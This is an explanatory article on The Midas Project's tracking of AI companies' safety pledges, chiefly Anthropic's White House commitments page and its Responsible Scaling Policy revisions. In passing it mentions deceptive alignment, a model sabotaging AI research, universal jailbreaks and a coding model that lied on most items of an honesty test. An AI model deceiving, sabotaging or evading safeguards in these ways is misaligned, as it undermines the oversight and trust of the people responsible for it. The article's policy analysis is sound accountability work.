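# The Midas Project's tracking of changes to Anthropic's safety commitments

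## What is The Midas Project, and how does it grade companies on their Seoul promises?

The Midas Project is an American nonprofit that monitors whether AI companies keep their public safety promises. Most of these promises are voluntary, and a company can often edit or drop one by changing a page on its own website. The group looks for such edits, publishes what it finds, and grades companies against pledges they have made to governments. In February 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, received the best mark on the group's report card. Over the following months the group criticised Anthropic twice, once for removing a set of pledges from its website and once over revisions to its main safety policy.

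### Origins, money and methods

Tyler Johnston founded The Midas Project in early 2024 and directs it. He had worked at The Humane League and the Good Food Institute, and he modeled the group on animal movement campaigns that put a company's reputation at risk until it changes a practice. When the group asked for donations on the funding site Manifund later in 2024, Johnston was its only full-time employee, and it had run on less than $25,000 plus volunteer help. Most of the money had come from individual donors. The largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Johnston was seeking another $119,000. He said some institutions found the work hard to support because it was so adversarial. He also acknowledged that the group had no strong record yet of changing what AI companies do, and that its campaigns might turn those companies' staff against safety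 concerns.

The Midas Project states on its donation page that it takes no direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, or from their leaders. That removes one conflict of interest, but the group is not a neutral assessor. Its stated purpose is to press companies into stronger safety practices, and grading them is one way it does this.

One of the first things Johnston built was an "AI safety change monitoring platform." The group's website now has a dashboard called Watchtower that lists changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and cases where a company appears to have broken its own policy.

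A case from January 2025 shows how this kind of monitoring works. OpenAI had published a system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests, for its o1 model on 5 December 2024 and later revised both the web page and the PDF. Johnston, who posts on the forum LessWrong as tylerjohnston, compared the old and new versions and put a file of every difference online. In the new text, OpenAI acknowledged that outside testers had examined a near-final version of o1, not the one it released. A note in the PDF dated this addition to 19 December, but the passage first appears in web archive copies between 6 and 7 January. The web page still listed 5 December as its last update. Anyone can repeat the comparison to see what changed and roughly when, but it can't show why OpenAI made the change or whether anyone there meant to hide it.

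Outsiders have reason to check voluntary commitments because there is usually no regulator to do it. Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article for The Midas Project's newsletter, argues that the problem is the arrangement more than the people, since companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance, and any company that slows down falls behind its rivals. She notes that California and New York have since passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but that these laws let the companies decide what the frameworks contain. Outside checks also matter because a company gains goodwill when it makes a promise and, if nobody looks again, keeps that goodwill whether or not it follows through.

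### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Midas Project grades companies on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, here called the Seoul commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, that sixteen companies had agreed to them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

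Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to demonstrate how the company meets eight numbered promises. In the text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, they come to this:

- I. Assess the risks of frontier models across their life cycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
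- II. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain the choice of thresholds, and monitor how close a model comes to them.
- III. Explain how the company will find and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or by securing its unreleased weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).
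- IV. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, do not develop or deploy the model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.
- V. Keep investing in the ability to do all of this.
- VI. Adhere to promises I to V, with internal governance, clear roles and enough resources.
- VII. Be publicly transparent about implementation, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.
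- VIII. Explain how outsiders such as governments and academics take part, if they do, in assessing the risks and the company's adherence.

Promise IV is the most important. In the government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until companies can make them safe. He added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany a voluntary commitment. However, each company chooses its own threshold for stopping, so the strength of the promise depends almost entirely on the threshold it sets under promise II. The text contains one safeguard against meaningless thresholds, a closing note that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached them.

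The commitments also say that the companies' approaches to meeting them "may evolve in the future" as the science develops, and that the companies will publicly explain any changes and their reasons for them. Rewriting a framework therefore doesn't in itself break the Seoul commitments, but rewriting it without a public explanation does. It is less clear how much a company may change. The permission covers approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which could mean that a company may change only how it carries out the eight promises. It could also mean that a company may change the substance of the promises, including the promise not to deploy, as long as it still pursues the general aims of managing risk, being accountable and being transparent. This broader reading would leave very little that a company could break, because paragraphs I to VIII are the only specific parts of the text.

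Anthropic already had a framework of this kind when it signed. In September 2023, it had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing potential catastrophic risks from its models. The policy centres on safeguards proportionate to the risks the company identifies, so more powerful models need stronger protection.

### How the Seoul tracker works

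Johnston put the Seoul Commitment Tracker online as the Paris summit opened and the deadline fell due. The tracker covers the sixteen original signatories. It grades each company on whether it has published a framework and on its progress on five key components of the pledge. The grades are letters, as in American schools, with F for a fail. Johnston said he would keep the tracker up to date as companies released or changed their policies.

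According to Johnston, the grade reflects the quality of the commitments as written and, "in cases where there is evidence", as implemented. He also told readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as "one opinionated take", and he invited corrections. The warning is fair, because somebody has to decide how vague a threshold can be before it stops counting as one, and another careful reader could decide differently. Other graders have tried to leave less room for judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Having more criteria makes a score easier to dispute point by point, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

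Publishing a document does not by itself earn a company full credit. Johnston criticized hedges in two frameworks from the week of the summit. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Johnston objected that this amounts to a promise to act when it suits Meta, which is how a company decides everything anyway. Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Johnston asked sarcastically whether he had missed a passage in the Seoul commitments that let companies abandon their promises when others did worse or when keeping them was against their commercial interests.

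The Seoul text lets approaches evolve and protects sensitive commercial information from disclosure, but it doesn't make the promises conditional on cost or on rivals' behaviour. Google's reasoning has some merit, since certain safeguards achieve little for society if only one developer adopts them, but Google did not state that condition when it signed. Johnston saw some use in hedged documents as public statements of intent that might support later regulation, but he wanted them labelled honestly. He compared them with the safeguards that Anthropic had described in advance for ASL-3, one of the RSP's numbered tiers of protection (AI Safety Levels). He understood those safeguards to be non-binding.

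### The results of February 2025

The Midas Project (2025) announced on 19 February that ten of the sixteen signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Six companies received an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

Since ten companies fell short on at least one component, the other six had publicly done everything on the list, yet none of them scored above a B-. The grade must therefore measure quality as well as completeness. The group's main complaint about quality was that every company's risk thresholds, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, were vague and did not cover enough. It also praised many of the policies, including Anthropic's, for dealing specifically with dangers that safety researchers had warned about, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and deceptive alignment, in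 which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

The three companies the group named seem to have fallen short in different ways. xAI had published what Gallagher describes as a draft made up largely of placeholders, and a fuller version did not follow until August 2025, six months late. Meta had a real policy, but it included the commercial escape clause that Johnston disliked. Mistral AI appears to have had no policy to grade. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which the evaluation group METR updated that December, lists twelve companies with published policies, and Mistral is not among them. Five other original signatories are also missing: IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The Midas Project did not name the failing companies in its announcement, so these six may not be the six that received F grades.

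Zach Stein-Perlman, who also follows the companies' safety policies, came to a similar view at the time. He counted about half of the committed companies as having published policies by the summit and called the new policies "vague and weak". He said a maximally lazy policy would have vague or extremely high thresholds, unspecified or poor tests, and a plan that amounts to saying the company will make the model safe. His agreement with Johnston supports the overall finding, though perhaps less than two fully independent reviews would, because both men write for the same small community of people worried about advanced AI. A later report card from the Future of Life Institute was also critical of two of the three named companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute gave xAI and Mistral failing overall grades in July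 2026, while Meta rose from sixth place to fourth.

The announcement gave Anthropic a B- but did not say which component kept the company from getting an A. Its criticism of vague thresholds and its praise for naming specific dangers applied to all the companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, a page of the company's Transparency Hub, connects its regular evaluations, its work with outside experts on threat models and its other risk practices to the Seoul commitments. That is the company's own account of how it complies, and the B- does not confirm or refute it item by item. The grade covers the RSP as it stood in February 2025, and Anthropic has revised the policy since, so the B- is not a verdict on its present commitments.

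Johnston was pessimistic about the results. Supporters of voluntary frameworks had hoped that companies would compete on safety to win talent and public trust, or that they would try out rules governments could later adopt. He saw little urgency to suggest that companies were competing. As for experimentation, he thought the policies differed mostly in how vaguely companies had written them while still claiming to manage risk.

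### Grading a text and checking conduct

The tracker's February 2025 grades mostly reflected the quality of each company's written policy, which is separate from whether the company followed it. There was little else to grade, because several frameworks were only days old. Grading Promise VI, to adhere to the other promises, requires evidence of what companies do, and the group's later Watchtower cases show how much that evidence varies.

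The clearest of them concerns xAI. In its August 2025 framework, the company committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company answered that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could see that the model exceeded the limit because xAI had published both the limit and the score.

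The evidence on Google is more circumstantial. In February 2026 the company released an updated "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model covered the update, and later that Google had run additional ones. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week afterwards, Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. She may well be right, but outsiders could not inspect the product to confirm it.

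In the same month, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity, and no independent body existed to settle the dispute before the release.

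The more precise a company's policy is, the better its text scores and the easier it is to accuse the company of breaking it, as happened to xAI. A company with a vague policy can hardly ever be shown to have broken it, so a fair comparison has to check both the text and the company's conduct. Even both checks together can miss a change to the policy itself. Gallagher files Anthropic's case under a separate heading, changing the rules. A company that rewrites a commitment before it comes due and then follows the new version will pass a check of its conduct, and it may also get a good grade for the new text if that is clear and detailed. Detecting the change requires comparing the new version with a saved copy of the old one.

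## What did Anthropic remove from its website in March 2025, and did its promise change?

In early March 2025, The Midas Project reported that a page of Anthropic's website no longer listed the White House commitments, the general AI safety pledges that Anthropic and six other companies had made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Anthropic replied that it still followed them, and the page listed them again by the end of August 2025. The promise does not seem to have changed. It is harder to say whether Anthropic has kept it, particularly on bias research, because the most detailed outside study barely covers that part.

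### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023. They promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated images and audio, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, research AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

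When The Midas Project reported the removal, it named two of these commitments, information sharing and research on bias. Both are weaker than they sound. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agree to "work toward" information sharing and commit to one concrete step, setting up or joining a forum that develops shared safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities, emerging threats and attempts to get around safeguards, but no company promises to tell the others anything specific. The wording is stronger in the White House's accompanying fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), where the companies commit to sharing information on managing AI risks with the rest of the industry, governments, civil society and academia.

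The promise on bias has a similar gap. In its heading, the companies pledge to prioritise research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". Under the heading, they recognise that avoiding bias is important, but they "commit generally" to supporting their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children, and managing risks proactively. They name no study, budget or result. Bias also comes up in the commitments on red-teaming and public reporting, so a company that dropped only the research pledge would still be committed to some testing and public reporting on bias.

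The companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until binding rules on "substantially the same issues" took effect. That sentence appears in the July 2023 text, which Anthropic signed, and in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the version for a second group of companies that joined in September. (The two versions differ on which models they cover, but the promises on information sharing and bias research don't mention particular models.) The commitments were therefore meant to last until the law changed, whoever was president. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this did not undo the companies' pledges. The California and New York laws on frontier safety frameworks came later, and they don't require research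 on bias.

### How the pledge disappeared

Anthropic had started its commitments page only a few months earlier. *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* (Swift, 2024) reported on 26 November 2024 that the company had quietly published a list of 72 promises from the previous sixteen months. That period began in July 2023, so the earliest were probably the White House commitments. Anthropic's policy chief described the page as an effort to "walk the walk" and hoped it might lead to an industry standard.

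Anthropic announced its Transparency Hub on 27 February 2025, according to *Company Data Deep Dive*, Plushcap's index of company blog posts. The hub was meant to bring together the documentation for various transparency schemes and voluntary commitments. The commitments page, previously called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments", became part of it.

The Midas Project then posted on X that the White House commitments were gone. The posts are known mainly from press accounts, including People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), published on 6 March, a week after the hub's launch. According to that article, the group found that the missing promises included those on information sharing and bias research. A later set of White House pledges, on AI-generated image-based sexual abuse, was still there.

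Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the same thread that "this isn't a change in substance", that it had caused some confusion, and that the company was working on a fix. He added, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments." People of Color in Tech took him to mean that the removal was unintentional, but the words it quotes don't establish that. They could describe either an editing mistake during the move to the hub or a deliberate tidying of the page that Anthropic regretted once people objected.

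A political motive is also possible. People of Color in Tech mentioned the removal alongside Trump's order promoting AI "free from ideological bias", and noted that several technology companies had recently removed language about diversity from their websites. The timing fits, but two details count against this explanation. Anthropic appears to have removed the whole set of commitments, including those on red-teaming and protecting model weights, which had little to do with the dispute over bias. It also kept the pledges on image-based abuse, which came from the Biden White House too. Neither detail is conclusive, since fighting sexual abuse material was much less divisive than fighting bias in AI.

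### What the saved copies show

Anthropic's own copies of the page give only limited help with the dates. One copy, which looks like the page before the removal, lists the White House commitments fourth of eight and is marked "Last updated Nov 19, 2024". Someone must have edited the page after November without updating that date, because the copy carries the Transparency Hub's name and describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude at work, as already launched. Plushcap dates that launch to 10 February 2025. OpenAI similarly edited the o1 system card without updating its date.

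So this copy may come from the days before the pledge went missing, or from after the fix. If the pledge disappeared during the move to the hub, the copy must come from after the fix, because it already has the hub's title.

The next copy, which Anthropic dated 28 August 2025, again lists the White House commitments fourth of eight. Clark's fix had gone through by then, possibly within days of his reply and possibly months later. Anthropic now offers archived versions of the page by half-year, starting with January to June 2025. An archive like that can easily miss a pledge that disappears and returns within a few weeks, so outside monitors need to save pages much more often.

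Both copies have another gap, which remained after the fix. After most descriptions of its practices, Anthropic adds a note naming the related commitments. The notes list the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the Seoul commitments and several narrower pledges, but never the general White House commitments. The only White House pledge they list is the one on image-based abuse. A reader who relied on the notes alone would have gotten the same impression that The Midas Project reported in March.

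Some of the work Anthropic describes on the page is relevant to the White House pledge, but the notes don't link the two. Under the heading on information sharing, Anthropic describes itself as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that develops safety standards. Joining such a forum is one of the White House commitments, but Anthropic ties that work to the G7 and Seoul pledges instead. It also mentions research on discriminatory model outputs without referring to the White House. In the version that Anthropic updated on 23 July 2026, the notes cite newer pledges, such as the Trusted Tech Alliance, and still leave out the general White House set. This doesn't show whether the pledge is still on the list, since in August 2025 it was on the list but absent from the notes.

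### Deleting a notice and withdrawing a promise

Deleting a notice about a promise, withdrawing the promise, and breaking it are separate acts. There is good evidence that Anthropic deleted a notice, since The Midas Project reported the deletion and Clark, in his reply, did not dispute it and promised a fix.

Deleting such a page does some harm even if nothing else changes. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the White House commitments or inform the public about them, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish. They also found that companies often retire documents or bury them several layers deep on their websites. Anthropic's page was one of the few places where a company listed its pledges and described what it was doing about them. Anthropic itself argued in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that a legal requirement would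 stop developers from withdrawing safety disclosures that are now voluntary.

There is no good evidence that Anthropic withdrew the promise. Anthropic made it publicly to the government, alongside six other companies, and the text remains in the White House archive regardless of changes to Anthropic's own site. The commitments contain no procedure for leaving, so the clearest sign of a withdrawal would be a statement from the company. Clark said the opposite, and the restored listing is consistent with that.

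Anthropic publicly reaffirmed the pledge after somebody complained about the deletion. The deletion was still a reasonable cause for worry, because companies rarely announce that they are abandoning a pledge, and a withdrawal would normally begin with a quiet deletion. If nobody had complained and the page had stayed the same for a year or two, it would have been fair to conclude that Anthropic no longer felt bound. Nobody outside the company can know whether it would have restored the entry without the complaint.

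### Was Anthropic keeping the commitments?

The best source on Anthropic's conduct is the study by Wang and colleagues, since neither Clark's reply nor the restored entry is evidence of it. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text, and scored 16 companies on them. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, not leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest until it reached a decision.

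Anthropic scored 80%, or 24 out of 30 indicators. Only OpenAI did better, with 25. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Anthropic's score is slightly inflated because it includes full marks on four indicators about marking AI-generated images and audio, and Claude produced only text. The researchers acknowledge that many companies met those indicators simply by not making image or audio models. Without them, Anthropic would still have a strong score of 20 out of 26, or 77%.

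Anthropic did well on information sharing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for testing. All 16 companies earned the point for belonging to a forum because they were in a consortium run by the same institute, so that point does little to distinguish them.

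The study has much less on bias. The researchers turned the seventh commitment into four indicators, on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children. None covers research on bias or discrimination, because the White House text mentions bias in the heading but not in the list of things the companies commit to do. The closest evidence is a point for red-teaming that covers every risk the White House listed, including bias. Again, only Anthropic and OpenAI earned it. Anthropic did not earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, which only Google and Inflection received. A missing point means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have done the work. The researchers also doubted whether commitments as vague as the seventh are meaningful.

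The larger limitation is that the researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, about two months before Anthropic removed the pledge. Their score shows that Anthropic had one of the best records in the industry shortly before the removal, but not whether anything changed afterwards.

The evidence for the later period comes mostly from Anthropic itself. In a report published under the G7 process on 22 April, Anthropic (2025) referred readers to the hub's section on sharing information about risks, so that section was still in use some weeks after the removal. On the August 2025 page, the company describes continued work with the Frontier Model Forum and with government testers in Britain and the United States. In the earlier copy of the information-sharing section, Anthropic said it had launched an initiative to fund outside evaluations of AI models. By August it had weakened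 this line to say only that it "may fund" them, although it still mentioned the initiative in another section.

Anthropic still said in July 2026 that it researches discriminatory model outputs. But it had pledged to prioritise this research, and the page gives no staffing or spending figures that would let an outsider judge whether it does.

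## How did Anthropic's scaling policy change by mid-2025, and what did critics object to?

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three times between September 2023 and May 2025. Critics objected mainly that it dropped a promise to define its next tier of safeguards in advance, and that it narrowed a security requirement eight days before releasing the first model it launched under that standard. Both changes were substantive, whereas Anthropic had said of the White House pledges that nothing changed in substance. The company recorded both changes in its own documents and called the updates that contained them minor.

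### How the policy worked

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection than it has. Each threshold triggers required safeguards, which Anthropic groups into AI Safety Levels. Each level has a deployment standard, which guards against misuse by users, and a security standard, which guards against theft of the model's weights.

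All of Anthropic's models had to meet at least ASL-2, whose security standard should stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 security should also stop most attempts by criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, and ASL-3 deployment measures should withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic had not yet detailed ASL-4, but expected its security standard to cover theft by states. The policy had four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for automating AI research.

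| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic must have in place |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use such weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme | ASL-4 deployment and security standards (expected) |
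| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a similar written case |

The numbering is confusing because the AI R&D-4 threshold requires only ASL-3 security. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks, which it listed as a capability to keep assessing.

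Anthropic ran a full assessment when a model's effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold since the last assessment, or when six months of improvements made after training had accumulated. Staff worked out how an attacker might use the model, tested a version without its safety training, and forecast how much better it might soon get. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the model was far enough below each threshold. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

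If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready by then, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any equally capable model until the security standard was in place.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025 without establishing that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes this as erring on the side of caution, which the policy allowed.

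### Four versions in twenty months

Anthropic's changelog gives these dates and main changes:

- Version 1.0, 19 September 2023. The original policy.
- Version 2.0, 15 October 2024. Anthropic redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards, where the term had also referred to models. It added a threshold for automated AI research and downgraded the one for autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold.
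- Version 2.1, 31 March 2025. Anthropic added CBRN-4, split the AI research threshold in two, and dropped its commitment to define tests for the next ASL ahead of time.
- Version 2.2, 14 May 2025. Anthropic excluded more kinds of insiders from the ASL-3 security standard.

Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 after finding in a review that it had not fully kept to version 1.0. According to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company had finished one round of evaluations three days late, some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the promised safety margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But it addressed two of them partly by lengthening the testing interval from three months to six, and by dropping the requirement for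 a sixfold safety margin because nobody could yet measure one reliably.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". A more detailed passage reads, "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". The definition was to cover both the dangerous capabilities and the tests for their warning signs. Anthropic wanted to always have rules ready for the next model without defining every level at the start. The tests were meant to give warning before a model became dangerous, so a company without them might not know when to stop training.

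The October 2024 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept a weaker form of this promise. Anthropic said it would add the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and test against them before deploying any model that had crossed an ASL-3 threshold. This moved the deadline from training to deployment, and Anthropic no longer promised to set out the tests in advance.

Anthropic explicitly gave up the original commitment in March 2025, writing in the changelog for version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it had "decided not to maintain" it. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so it would instead reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on the updates page includes this new commitment but not the one it replaced.

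On the day Claude Opus 4 launched, Obsolete published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* by the journalist Garrison Lovely, which reported that Anthropic was treating the model as ASL-3 although its current policy did not define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. This reply establishes which policy was in force, but it does not explain why Anthropic had to drop the 2023 promise, since the company could still have written tests for the next threshold under the new definition of an ASL. It also omits that Anthropic did not formally drop the promise until seven weeks before the launch.

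After the article appeared, Anthropic added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Version 2.2 does include CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, so Anthropic had described what would trigger ASL-4. But the policy does not contain the warning-sign tests, which were the other half of the promise. Anthropic said it had ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-4, so it must have assessed the model somehow. If the tests are fixed beforehand, though, nobody can adjust them after seeing how the model performs.

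Anthropic's general argument against fixed tests, made in October 2024, was that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. That is a fair point about detailed tests, but the company could have published placeholder tasks for ASL-4. It had done so for ASL-3 in 2023, when it listed five tasks and said it would almost certainly change them.

Lovely also updated the article to say that a redline linked from the updates page discussed the change. The redline weakens any accusation of concealment, but readers had to open a PDF to learn of the change because the page's summary omitted it. The page links a redline for version 2.2 but none for versions 2.0 or 2.1, in which Anthropic altered and then dropped the promise. The version 2.2 redline probably covered the change only because it reproduced the older changelog entries.

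It is harder to say whether Anthropic would have broken the promise if the promise had stayed in the policy. Under version 1.0, the deadline depended on whether the model set off the ASL-3 warning tests, which Anthropic designed to go off early. The deadline could therefore have arrived even though the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model. Anthropic never published the 2023 tests for weapons risks, so outsiders can't work out whether the model would have set them off.

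### The change to ASL-3 security

The second dispute is about which employees Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model. In October 2024, Anthropic promised controls "to mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, it changed "most" to "basic" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". Lovely came to see this change as the more significant retreat.

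In the new footnote, Anthropic applies the word "sophisticated" to anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An employee with no particular skill at theft is therefore a sophisticated insider if the job comes with the right permissions. The standard still lists internal employees among the attackers it covers, so a reader who skipped the footnote would easily miss the exception.

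The day after the launch, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes model weights or how many employees could get access to one. If the phrase covers everyone who works with the weights other than through a restricted interface, it could include a large share of the technical staff. Greenblatt also argued that hackers commonly break in by taking over an insider's account. ASL-3 must still stop organised cybercrime groups, but Anthropic did not say what happens when such a group uses an excluded employee's account.

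Anthropic explained the change in its changelog. It said the danger for CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards on almost any request) than through theft. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the weights. For AI R&D-4, it said the main danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which requires no theft.

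The argument about weapons is reasonable, and Greenblatt had some sympathy for it, though he noted that a stolen model could still spread widely. The argument about AI research is weaker. A model that can replace junior researchers would be valuable to a less careful developer, who could use it to catch up. ASL-3 security also has to be enough for every model between AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, and models near the top of that range would be much more attractive to steal.

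The redline is a better answer here than in the ASL-4 dispute because it marks this exact change. Anthropic also announced the change on its updates page, so it was not secret. Neither the redline nor the explanation gives the number of employees excluded or a reason for the change that week.

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had failed to meet its own standard and so lowered it. He acknowledged other possibilities, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company began preparing for ASL-3 when its latest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need those protections. Months of preparation could have revealed a requirement that Anthropic could not meet, or one that its staff came to think pointless. There is no public evidence that the company was out of compliance before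 14 May. The policy already provided for interim measures when safeguards were not ready, and Anthropic has not said whether it used them.

### The Midas Project's article of July 2025

Jack Kelly argued in a July 2025 article for The Midas Project that Anthropic had set the thresholds in its RSP too high, weakened the policy at the last minute, and written it in unclear language.

The Midas Project had discovered the missing White House pledges itself, but most of this material was already public. Lovely had reported the ASL-4 change in May, and Greenblatt had described the insider change, called the top thresholds extremely high, and complained about an undefined term. Both worked from documents Anthropic had published. The group added its own judgement of the policy as a whole, and anyone can check that judgement against the text.

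The criticism of the thresholds holds up best for AI research. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute behind the best models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. More computing power contributed 4.2-fold, better algorithms 2.8-fold and improvements after training threefold. A model reaches AI R&D-5 when two years of such progress happen, or seem likely to happen, in one. That means growth of 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000. This amounts to doubling the pace of progress, which is less extreme than the figure sounds, but it is still a late point to start requiring protection against theft by states. Because progress also depends on computing power, research itself would have to speed up by more than a factor of two. Greenblatt guessed about five.

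Anthropic had also raised the threshold at which a model's autonomy required ASL-3 safeguards. In version 1.0, a model needed them if it passed half of a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended computers. One success in ten tries counted as passing a task. Under version 2.0, a model that passed similar tasks only triggered more testing and a goal of being close to ASL-3 security. Anthropic said that abilities at this level no longer seemed to justify the full standard. The new threshold, full automation of a junior researcher, is much higher, though Anthropic may have been right to drop the old one. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledged that adding earlier thresholds for automated research might be sensible.

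The weapons thresholds give the charge less support. CBRN-4 is demanding, since a model must enable a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. But CBRN-3 was low enough to trigger ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, while Anthropic was still unsure whether the model had crossed it. Anthropic must treat a model as over a threshold when it cannot show otherwise, which makes every threshold somewhat lower in practice, though how much lower depends on how honestly the company judges its own evidence.

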